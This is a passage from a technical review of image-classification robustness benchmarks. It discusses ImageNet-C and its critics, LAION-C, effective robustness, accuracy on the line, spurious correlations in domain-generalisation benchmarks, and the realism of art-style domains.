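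Fifteen types are still a small sample. ResNet-50's error rate ranges from about 32% for brightness to 77% for impulse noise. If the types were random draws from all possible corruptions, the estimate of its average error on a new type would have a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points for a new domain on PACS. The true uncertainty is larger because several of the types are similar. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes two corruptions as overlapping when networks that are robust to one tend to be robust to the other, and argues that robustness estimates vary a lot with the choice of corruptions.

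### Augmentations that resemble the test

Several methods that greatly improved ImageNet-C scores rely on augmentation. AugMix, for example, combines common image transformations and blends the results. These methods exclude any transformation identical to a test corruption, but Mintun and colleagues argue that this is not enough.

Researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested them on images with motion blur, which none of the training images contained. Changing the colours of the training images did not help. But networks trained on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves did much better than the baseline, probably because these overlays look blurred.

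To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each transformation $t$ by $f(t)$, its average effect on the features that a network computes from an image. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption $c$ is then

$$d=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\right\|$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations that the method produces. The formula uses the closest of these because a network needs few examples to learn from. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. They then trained networks with 512 different combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

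If resemblance explains the gains on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space, including sparkles, wave patterns and a checkerboard of blanked-out squares. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection before looking at any results for augmentation methods. The new benchmark is called ImageNet-C-bar. These are the error rates, with each method's gain over ordinary training:

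| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
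| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score almost the same on ImageNet-C but differ by 4.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and its gain almost disappears when the test has fewer corruptions of that kind. The figures for ANT and DeepAugment are less exact because those networks also had different training settings from the baseline.

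Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation. These networks did not do consistently worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so ImageNet-C-bar is not simply harder. A small vision transformer, for instance, had an error rate of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar.

All the augmentation methods still beat ordinary training on the new corruptions, and DeepAugment with AugMix keeps more than half of its gain. But some of the remaining gains depend on one or two corruptions. Blue sample noise is much like impulse noise, although the two are far apart by the distance measure. Without blue sample noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix keeps a larger advantage, at 54.3%.

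They can also answer that cameras often produce noise and blur but hardly ever produce wave patterns. This is a good argument for using such augmentations when noise and blur are the corruptions a system will encounter. It doesn't justify treating an ImageNet-C score as a measure of general robustness, which was the original hope for the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruption types like data, with dissimilar types for training, validation and testing, which would require many more than the 15 types in ImageNet-C.

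### Corruptions that follow the scene's geometry

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, criticise ImageNet-C for ignoring distance. Its motion blur affects the whole picture evenly, whereas a moving camera blurs nearby objects more than distant ones. They made 20 corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. In their fog, for example, the colour of a pixel $x$ is

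$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

where $R$ is the clean colour, $A$ is the light from the fog itself, $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ sets how thick the fog is. If $\beta$ is 0.1 per metre, a dog five metres away keeps 61% of its own colour and a house 30 metres away keeps only 5%. Other corruptions add shadows, put only part of the scene in focus, or move the viewpoint so that one object hides another.

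ImageNet photographs do not include the distances from the camera to objects in the scene, so Kar and colleagues estimated them with another network. On scenes with known distances, a network's errors on images made with the estimated distances had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images made with the true ones. Kar and colleagues also compared their focus effects with those of Adobe After Effects, a commercial editing program, on 200 images, and found a correlation of 0.80. The plain defocus blur of ImageNet-C matched the After Effects images less well. But those images are artificial too, so the test does not show how closely either method's blur resembles that of a badly focused photograph.

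On ImageNet, networks ranked in broadly the same order under the 3D corruptions as on ImageNet-C. However, adding AugMix to DeepAugment helped much less on the 3D corruptions than on ImageNet-C. This supports Mintun and colleagues, since the same addition had lowered the error by 5.6 points on ImageNet-C but only 2.7 on ImageNet-C-bar. The 3D set is not much more varied than the older set. In tests of estimating surface orientation, the average correlation between a network's errors on two corruptions was 0.28 within the 3D set and 0.32 within the older one.

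### LAION-C

Many newer networks learn from huge collections of web images, in which blur, noise and compression are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C's corruptions are therefore no longer new to such networks. They searched LAION, a public web collection, and easily found pictures like those in ImageNet-C. They also measured FID, a standard distance between distributions of image features, and found it was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and their own benchmark, LAION-C. They cite networks' worse performance on LAION-C as further evidence, but its images could be harder to classify without being less familiar.

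Their benchmark has six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short line segments.
- Glitched moves parts of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric Shapes covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes.
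- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 patches from other photographs.

Li, Klein and colleagues applied these six distortions at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, which gave 131,040 images. They reduced the labels to 16 broad classes, such as dog and boat, so that people could take the same test. Nineteen students looked at 600 images each. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. Each student apparently saw only two of the distortions, so the best human average combines the results of several people.

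| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | EVA, best network (%) | GPT-4o (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
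| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

EVA's lead over the best person comes entirely from the last three distortions. At the highest intensity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that networks then rely on the remaining background. If so, part of the lead comes from guessing well from context rather than recognising the object.

Pretraining may also have helped. EVA was trained partly to fill in hidden parts of images, which is a little like recognising an object partly covered by stickers, so Mintun and colleagues' objection could apply here too. Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because BEiT v2, which was trained in a similar way, reached 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

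To check that the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified, Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned a network on training photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines. LAION-C can therefore distinguish between networks as long as their developers don't train on it, but its distortions are even further from ordinary photography than those of ImageNet-C. Across 40 networks that did fairly well on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks ranked about 83% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.66).

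### Recent scores

The largest networks now have little room to improve on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6% for the network of the same name, which was trained on unlabelled images and then fitted with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 24.1%, and SigLIP 2, trained on captioned images, scored 30.0%. Given AlexNet's error rates, an mCE of 19.6% means DINOv3 misclassifies roughly 15% of corrupted images, compared with 11.6% of clean ones.

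Some scores from 2026 measure something different and look far worse. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026) tested a fairly small version of CLIP at severity 5 only, without training it on ImageNet. It classified 24.5% of all the images correctly, 11.1% of those with Gaussian noise and 35.9% of those with fog. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar average of 25.7% for CLIP.

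Kim and colleagues' own method raised the average to 36.9% by updating the model on the unlabelled test images as they arrived, which makes the task closer to domain adaptation than to the original test. Such updates can also lower accuracy. TENT, an older method that makes a model more confident in its own predictions, reduced CLIP's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 11.1% to 5.2%. Self-ensembling had failed in a similar way on DomainNet.

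Models that answer questions about pictures need a different score, because they can guess some answers from the text alone. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, divide the loss of accuracy by the benefit of seeing the picture at all:

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}$$

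Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, answered 90.7% of one set of questions correctly with the pictures and 43.0% without them, a gain of 47.7 percentage points. Across 133 kinds of change to the pictures, its accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 points, or 3.5% of that gain, but the worst change lowered it by 29.4 points. An average such as mCE would hide such a large drop.

The harm also depended little on how bad the pictures looked. Across nine open models, severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Flipping the picture upside down, which is not one of ImageNet-C's corruptions, did more harm than 39 of the 42 adjustable changes at their highest setting.

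Weather is still a problem for current models. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about degraded video, open models lost an average of 9.5 points on driving scenes with snow, 8.9 with rain and 8.7 with fog.

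## Whether robustness on one test predicts robustness on another

The argument for larger and more varied benchmarks assumes that a model that does well on them will also do better under untested shifts. This could happen because the model is a better classifier overall, which helps on nearly every test, or because it has become less sensitive to changes in the images. Researchers have looked for both effects by running hundreds or thousands of models on many test sets. Better classification usually carries over from one test to another, but lower sensitivity often does not.

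### Test sets made from real images

Most of the evidence concerns models trained on ImageNet, because several groups have collected new test images for its classes:

- ImageNet-V2 is a second set of photographs, which its makers collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, such as paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos.
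- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 natural photographs from 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 misclassified.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of renditions, such as cartoons, of ImageNet classes. ImageNet's original annotators were told to accept only photographs, so its training data contains few renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid annotators to pick out the matching images, and had graduate students check the labels. They preferred classes that people often depict, such as strawberries rather than radiators, and wanted to avoid asking annotators to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier.

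ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. This overlap could matter for ImageNet-DG, the larger benchmark for CLIP described earlier, which uses ImageNet-Sketch as a source domain and ImageNet-R as a target. Unless its makers removed the shared drawings, some of its test images are also available for training.

### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They count 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training, 86 with a method meant to increase robustness and 30 trained on much more data, but these add up to 194, not 204. Some of the conditions were natural shifts, meaning sets of unmodified images such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. The others were synthetic, including 38 kinds of corruption.

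Taori and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the standard ImageNet test against its accuracy on a natural shift, and the ordinary models fell close to a line. The fit was nearly perfect for ImageNet-V2 ($r^2$ of 1.00) and good for ObjectNet (0.95). Every ordinary model was less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on the standard test, but models that did better on the standard test also did better on ImageNet-V2. In an experiment the paper cites, people did about equally well on both, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the drop.

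A new training method can therefore raise accuracy on a shifted test just by producing a better classifier. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. They fit the line to the ordinary models only, after replacing each accuracy $x$ with its logit, $\ln(x/(1-x))$. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve.

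Two imaginary models show how a model can classify more shifted images correctly and still have lower effective robustness. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose the fitted line is $\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x)=0.9\,\mathrm{logit}(x)-0.5$, where $x$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\beta(x)$ is the predicted accuracy on the shifted one. For model A, the logit of 0.80 is 1.39, so the line gives 0.9 × 1.39 − 0.5 = 0.75, which corresponds to an accuracy of 68%. Model A's effective robustness is its actual accuracy minus this prediction, or 75 − 68 = 7 points. For model B, the line predicts 81%, so its effective robustness is about −5 points.

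Most users would still choose model B, which is why Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when someone applies a robustness method to a given model. The two measures can have opposite signs. One test scores a model on its worst prediction among neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but for ResNet-50 the training lowered shifted accuracy by an average of 8.5 points. The adversarially trained models lost less accuracy than equally accurate ordinary models would, but they started from a much lower accuracy, so they still did worse on the shifted frames.

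### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

Effective robustness to corruptions only weakly predicts effective robustness to new photographs, which suggests that ImageNet-C does not measure robustness in general. Across models with special training or extra data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and to the new photographs in ImageNet-V2, so the first accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in the second. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

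ImageNet-V2 is an awkward test to use here because models show so little effective robustness on it. Among fairly accurate models, the highest value that Taori and colleagues highlight is 2.1 percentage points. The standard error of an accuracy near 70% on 10,000 images is almost 0.5 points, so chance alone would lower the correlation. However, they repeated the comparison with the other natural shifts and reached similar conclusions.

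Averaging over many corruptions also hides differences between them. Robustness to changed brightness or Gaussian blur predicted results on new photographs better than robustness to most other corruptions did. But training on brightened or blurred images did not give models much effective robustness on those photographs, so the correlation does not show how to improve the models.

The same divide appears in the related problem of estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled shifted images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten methods on 29 shifted datasets. The methods work on synthetic corruptions, the usual test in earlier research, but perform poorly on complex natural shifts.

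ImageNet-A shows that a harder test isn't necessarily more informative. It contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. For more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Initial scores were very low, but newer networks closed the gap much faster than they did on ImageNet-V2, where the initial drop was smaller.

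### More training data

The main exceptions in Taori and colleagues' results were models trained on much more data, and even these were inconsistent. On the natural dataset shifts, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. NoisyStudent, a very large network also trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, had 1.1, so its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the predicted 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection was slightly less accurate than predicted, with an effective robustness of −0.2.

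To find out what kind of growth in training data improves effective robustness, Taori and colleagues shrank ImageNet's training set. In one experiment they reduced the images per class by factors of up to 32, and in another they cut the classes from 1,000 to as few as 125. Varying the number of images or classes from the same source changed accuracy but not effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

This result about training data is relevant to benchmarks because classifiers are trained on their source domains. A benchmark with ten times as many photographs from the same websites might give better classifiers without making them less sensitive to a new domain. Taori and colleagues add that growing a dataset beyond the size of ImageNet might have a different effect, which their experiment could not test.

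### Evidence that some augmentations do carry over

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the strict division between synthetic and natural robustness. Along with ImageNet-R, they built three other test sets to find out whether methods that help on artificial corruptions also help on real images:

- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurred photographs from Flickr, in 100 ImageNet classes.
- StreetView StoreFronts has shopfronts in 20 business categories. Models train on pictures taken in North America in 2019, and the test pictures come from France, earlier years or an older camera.
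- DeepFashion Remixed has photographs of clothing, with separate tests for changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden.

They also introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training photographs by passing them through an image-compression or image-enlarging network whose internal workings have been randomly altered. Style transfer, another augmentation they compared, repaints photographs with the textures of artworks. The table shows a ResNet-50's error rates on ImageNet-R and the shopfronts, so lower figures are better.

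| Training | ImageNet photographs, same 200 classes (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Shopfronts, North America (%) | Shopfronts, France (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

DeepAugment lowers the error on renditions by 6.1 points but raises it on French shopfronts by 2.4. Style transfer also lowers the first and raises the second. French buildings and shop designs look different, and the signs are presumably in another language, so changing the textures of the training images helps little. Images from an older camera or from earlier years raised the ordinary network's error by less than 1.5 points, so they are weak tests of any method.

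Combining DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs was 8.0%, almost the same as without augmentation, so better classification of photographs cannot explain the improvement on ImageNet-R.

On the real blurry photographs, every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C helped again: larger networks, augmentation, pretraining on more data, and self-attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of an image. This supports using artificial blur to predict performance on real blur, but gives no direct evidence about snow, compression or a change of country. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude more broadly that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real-world robustness, which goes too far because blur is only one of its four groups of corruptions.

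On the clothing photographs, no method did much more than improve performance under familiar conditions. The ordinary network's score, a form of average precision, fell from 77.6 under familiar conditions to an average of 55.1 under shifted ones. Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data gave the best average under shifted conditions, 58.3, but it also raised the score under familiar conditions to 80.8, so the drop remained 22.5 points.

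### Where the two studies disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as evidence against Taori and colleagues, but the two groups' findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Taori and colleagues tested DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R themselves and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Both groups therefore agree that a synthetic augmentation can help on real renditions. They also agree that no single test is enough and recommend testing on several natural shifts.

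The two groups disagree about how much weight to give each test. Taori and colleagues' finding of little or no benefit rests mainly on photographs, in sets such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, and on video frames. The successes that Hendrycks and colleagues report are on renditions and blur, which alter texture and fine detail much as the augmentations do. This difference is consistent with Mintun and colleagues' results with corruptions, which suggest that an augmentation helps most on test images that it resembles in some way, so the robustness that carries over is to a particular kind of change.

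Extra training data shows a similar pattern. Pretraining on ten times as many labelled ImageNet pictures lowered the error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images lowered a larger network's error from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram users post plenty of art. Hendrycks and colleagues note that ImageNet-R may not be a distribution shift for such a network. The gain may come from drawings in the pretraining data rather than from the number of images.

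### Accuracy on the line

The line that Taori and colleagues found also appears outside ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks, and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. They transformed the accuracies with the probit, which is much like the logit. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed accuracy on shifted data that the line accounts for.

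| Training data | Shifted test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | newly collected images of the same classes (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
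| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Pretrained models followed the same line as models trained from scratch for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but a different line for the wildlife photographs, which is why the table lists them separately.

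This regularity is much stronger than theory guarantees. Bounds like the one quoted earlier for domain adaptation limit how far the two accuracies can differ, but they allow almost any pattern within that limit. Where the line holds, a developer can use familiar data alone to pick the best of several models and expect it to be among the best on the shifted data.

If accuracy on two shifted tests rises with in-domain accuracy, the two tests will rank models similarly even when neither measures anything about robustness that the in-domain test does not. Agreement between benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. To test whether robustness itself carries over, researchers need models whose accuracy under shift is higher or lower than their in-domain accuracy predicts.

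The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not hold in some important cases. Miller and colleagues found no clear trend for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. They tentatively explain this using a simple model with normally distributed data, in which the trend depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance. The trend was also less regular for the wildlife photographs when they split the training and test images differently.

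The most worrying exception is Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images used to test tumour detection. The shifted images come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and they differ from the training images mainly in how the tissue was stained and imaged. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy on the training hospitals a better predictor of accuracy on the new one.

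Models' accuracy on shifted data can even fall as their accuracy on familiar data rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

### When a benchmark cannot detect shortcuts

Many domain generalisation methods aim to stop a classifier from using spurious features, which correlate with the correct label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that learned to look for the tube would miss patients who had not yet received treatment.

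If spurious features did serious harm on the usual benchmarks, the models that relied on them most would tend to do well in-domain and badly on the target domain, so target accuracy would not rise consistently with in-domain accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude that most leading benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that they lack the shifts needed to test for this problem.

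They consider a benchmark well specified if its shift exposes reliance on spurious features, meaning that a model using only the stable features does better on the target than one that also uses the spurious ones. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold.

In Colored MNIST, for example, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that recognises every digit by its shape scores 75% in any domain. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, so a classifier that follows colour averages 85% across the two and beats the one that follows shape. In the third domain, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so the colour classifier scores 10% while the shape classifier still scores 75%.

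If colour agreed with the label 78% of the time in the third domain, the association would be weaker than in training, but following colour would still beat following shape by three points. A method that successfully ignored colour would therefore score worse and appear to have failed. Ignoring colour improves the score only if the correlation changes enough to make following colour less accurate than following shape, which in this example happens below 75%.

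Adding source domains helps only if they include the relevant change. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests this by adding a domain to Colored MNIST. When colour correlated with the label in the same direction in the added domain as in the other source domains, ordinary methods still did far worse on the reversed domain than on the others. When the added domain already had the reversed correlation, the gap was much smaller. Models trained on two benchmarks with four domains each can therefore learn to use colour very differently.

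The number of training images can also matter. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that, on another version of Colored MNIST, ERM trained on 500 images scored 69.0% on the shifted test, compared with 82.0% for a classifier given the digits in grey. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0% and 93.0%, so more data closed most of the gap without any special method. The paper also suggests that methods for removing spurious features work best when a simple cue such as colour shifts strongly, and that the subtler shifts in DomainBed's datasets can weaken the conditions these methods need.

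Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of distribution shifts from practical applications. Most showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tended to have higher accuracy on the shifted one. The researchers recommend looking for events that naturally change correlations, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI also reports their warning against averaging results across datasets, because the average can hide results from the few datasets that test for spurious features.

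A missing line does not prove that a benchmark is well specified, since random variation between training runs could also blur the trend. In practice, a line does not quite prove that the benchmark is misspecified either. If every model a researcher plots relies on the same shortcut to the same extent, their accuracies can still rise together on a target where a model without the shortcut would do better, so the test needs a varied set of models.

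### Whether reversed correlations are common enough to matter

Defenders of the usual benchmarks can reply that a correlation found in most places is not spurious. If cows usually stand on grass, a classifier should use the grass as evidence, and a test that reverses the association would be less realistic than one that keeps it.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a simulation in which a model that used every feature beat one that used only the causal feature when the relationships stayed the same. The causal model won when the relationship between the other features and the outcome reversed. But the paper finds that such changes were minimal in the real datasets from an earlier study by Nastl and Hardt, where using all the features had worked best.

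Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy can hold on average but fail for some people or objects, which can harm them. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and searched each target domain for a subset of images on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. They used some models to find the subset and others to check it. The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation was around −0.3 or lower.

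| Target domain | Images | Images in the subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Chest X-rays from a source not used in training | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

The correlation between in-domain accuracy and accuracy on all the PACS sketches was 0.81, which gives an R² of about 0.66. This is a much looser fit than most of those Miller and colleagues found. For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target domain but −0.60 in the selected subset. A hospital that chose its model by average accuracy could therefore choose one that does worse than other models on most of these patients.

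Because the search looks for reversals, it will also find accidental ones, but two checks make pure chance an unlikely explanation. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets, and the main X-ray result held, though more weakly, when it was checked on models with a different type of architecture from those used in the search. Among images that most models got wrong, the correlation was near zero, which suggests that general difficulty does not cause the reversals.

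Consistent labelling quirks are harder to exclude. Some VLCS images fit more than one label, so a model that recognises people better may be more likely to be marked wrong on a street scene labelled "car". The VLCS subset could contain many such images even if no shortcut is involved. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tried to describe the subsets automatically, but the descriptions were unreliable. For PACS, where every target image is a sketch, they included "extreme weather conditions".

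The X-rays come with medical records, which give a better clue to what misled the models. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in a selected subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). This modest difference does not identify the misleading feature, but a hospital could investigate it. PACS has no comparable records, and its reversed subset is small. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected 60% of the sketches, the correlation was about zero, and with larger selections it became strongly positive.

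## Whether art styles and web images stand for conditions of use

Whether a benchmark represents real-world variation is a clear question only once someone has said which part of the world it should represent. A hospital choosing an X-ray model has a rough idea of the images the model will have to read, because they will be X-rays of its future patients. It is much harder to think of a system that would need to label photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

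### What a representative benchmark would require

In domain generalisation, the population of interest is all the domains where a model might be used, such as every hospital that might use a tumour detector or every place where a wildlife project might put a camera. If researchers drew the test domains at random from that population, average accuracy on them would estimate average accuracy in use, and adding domains would make the estimate more precise. Blanchard and colleagues' assumption that domains are draws from one distribution, $\mu$, describes this situation.

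The four datasets use domains for which older collections, websites or image searches could supply pictures, so their domains are not a sample from a defined population. The standard errors calculated earlier for a new domain therefore do not refer to any definite set of new domains. OfficeHome comes closest to a real use, because a shop could train a classifier on product pictures and then need it to recognise customers' snapshots.

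A benchmark also needs a realistic task, however well its domains are sampled. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) judge a benchmark's realism by its data, its task and metric, and its split between training and test data. PACS does well only on the data. Its images are drawings and paintings that people really made, but few applications need to sort pictures into dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people, and a developer who expected sketches would rarely train without any. Koh and colleagues give a similar example of a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested at night, although any sensible training set would include both. They still consider datasets like PACS useful for experiments, because a single, clearly defined shift is easier to analyse.

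### The dispute over cartoons and sketches

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz objected that anyone who wants to classify cartoons could collect and label a small set of them. They also questioned why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to recognise cartoons. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tests.

Li and colleagues had raised much the same objection four years earlier to benchmarks containing only photographs. Because photographs are so plentiful, they argued, a researcher could collect enough from the target domain, or enough variety to cover every domain, and would then not need domain generalisation. They considered sketches and some styles of art truly scarce, however. Both groups therefore think domain generalisation is worthwhile where target data are hard to get, but they disagree about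 whether this applies to drawings.

The datasets make it hard to believe that sketches are scarce. PACS has more than twice as many sketches as photographs, and DomainNet has about 70,000 sketches besides its 172,500 quick drawings. Scarcity is more plausible for a narrow style, such as the work of one painter, but PACS and DomainNet each put all their paintings into a single domain. A benchmark that followed Li and colleagues' argument would hold out individual styles.

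Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's objection also applies to their own suggestion, since a new hospital could label some of its images too. When Koh and colleagues added one labelled slide from a new hospital to a tumour detector's training data, accuracy on that hospital's other slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

The better reason to prefer hospitals to cartoons is that every new hospital needs fresh labels from a pathologist, whereas someone who labels a few thousand cartoons once can train a cartoon classifier. Wildlife projects also need new labels as they install new cameras. Koh and colleagues count both expensive data collection and a steady supply of new domains as reasons to treat a problem as domain generalisation, and neither applies well to cartoons in general.

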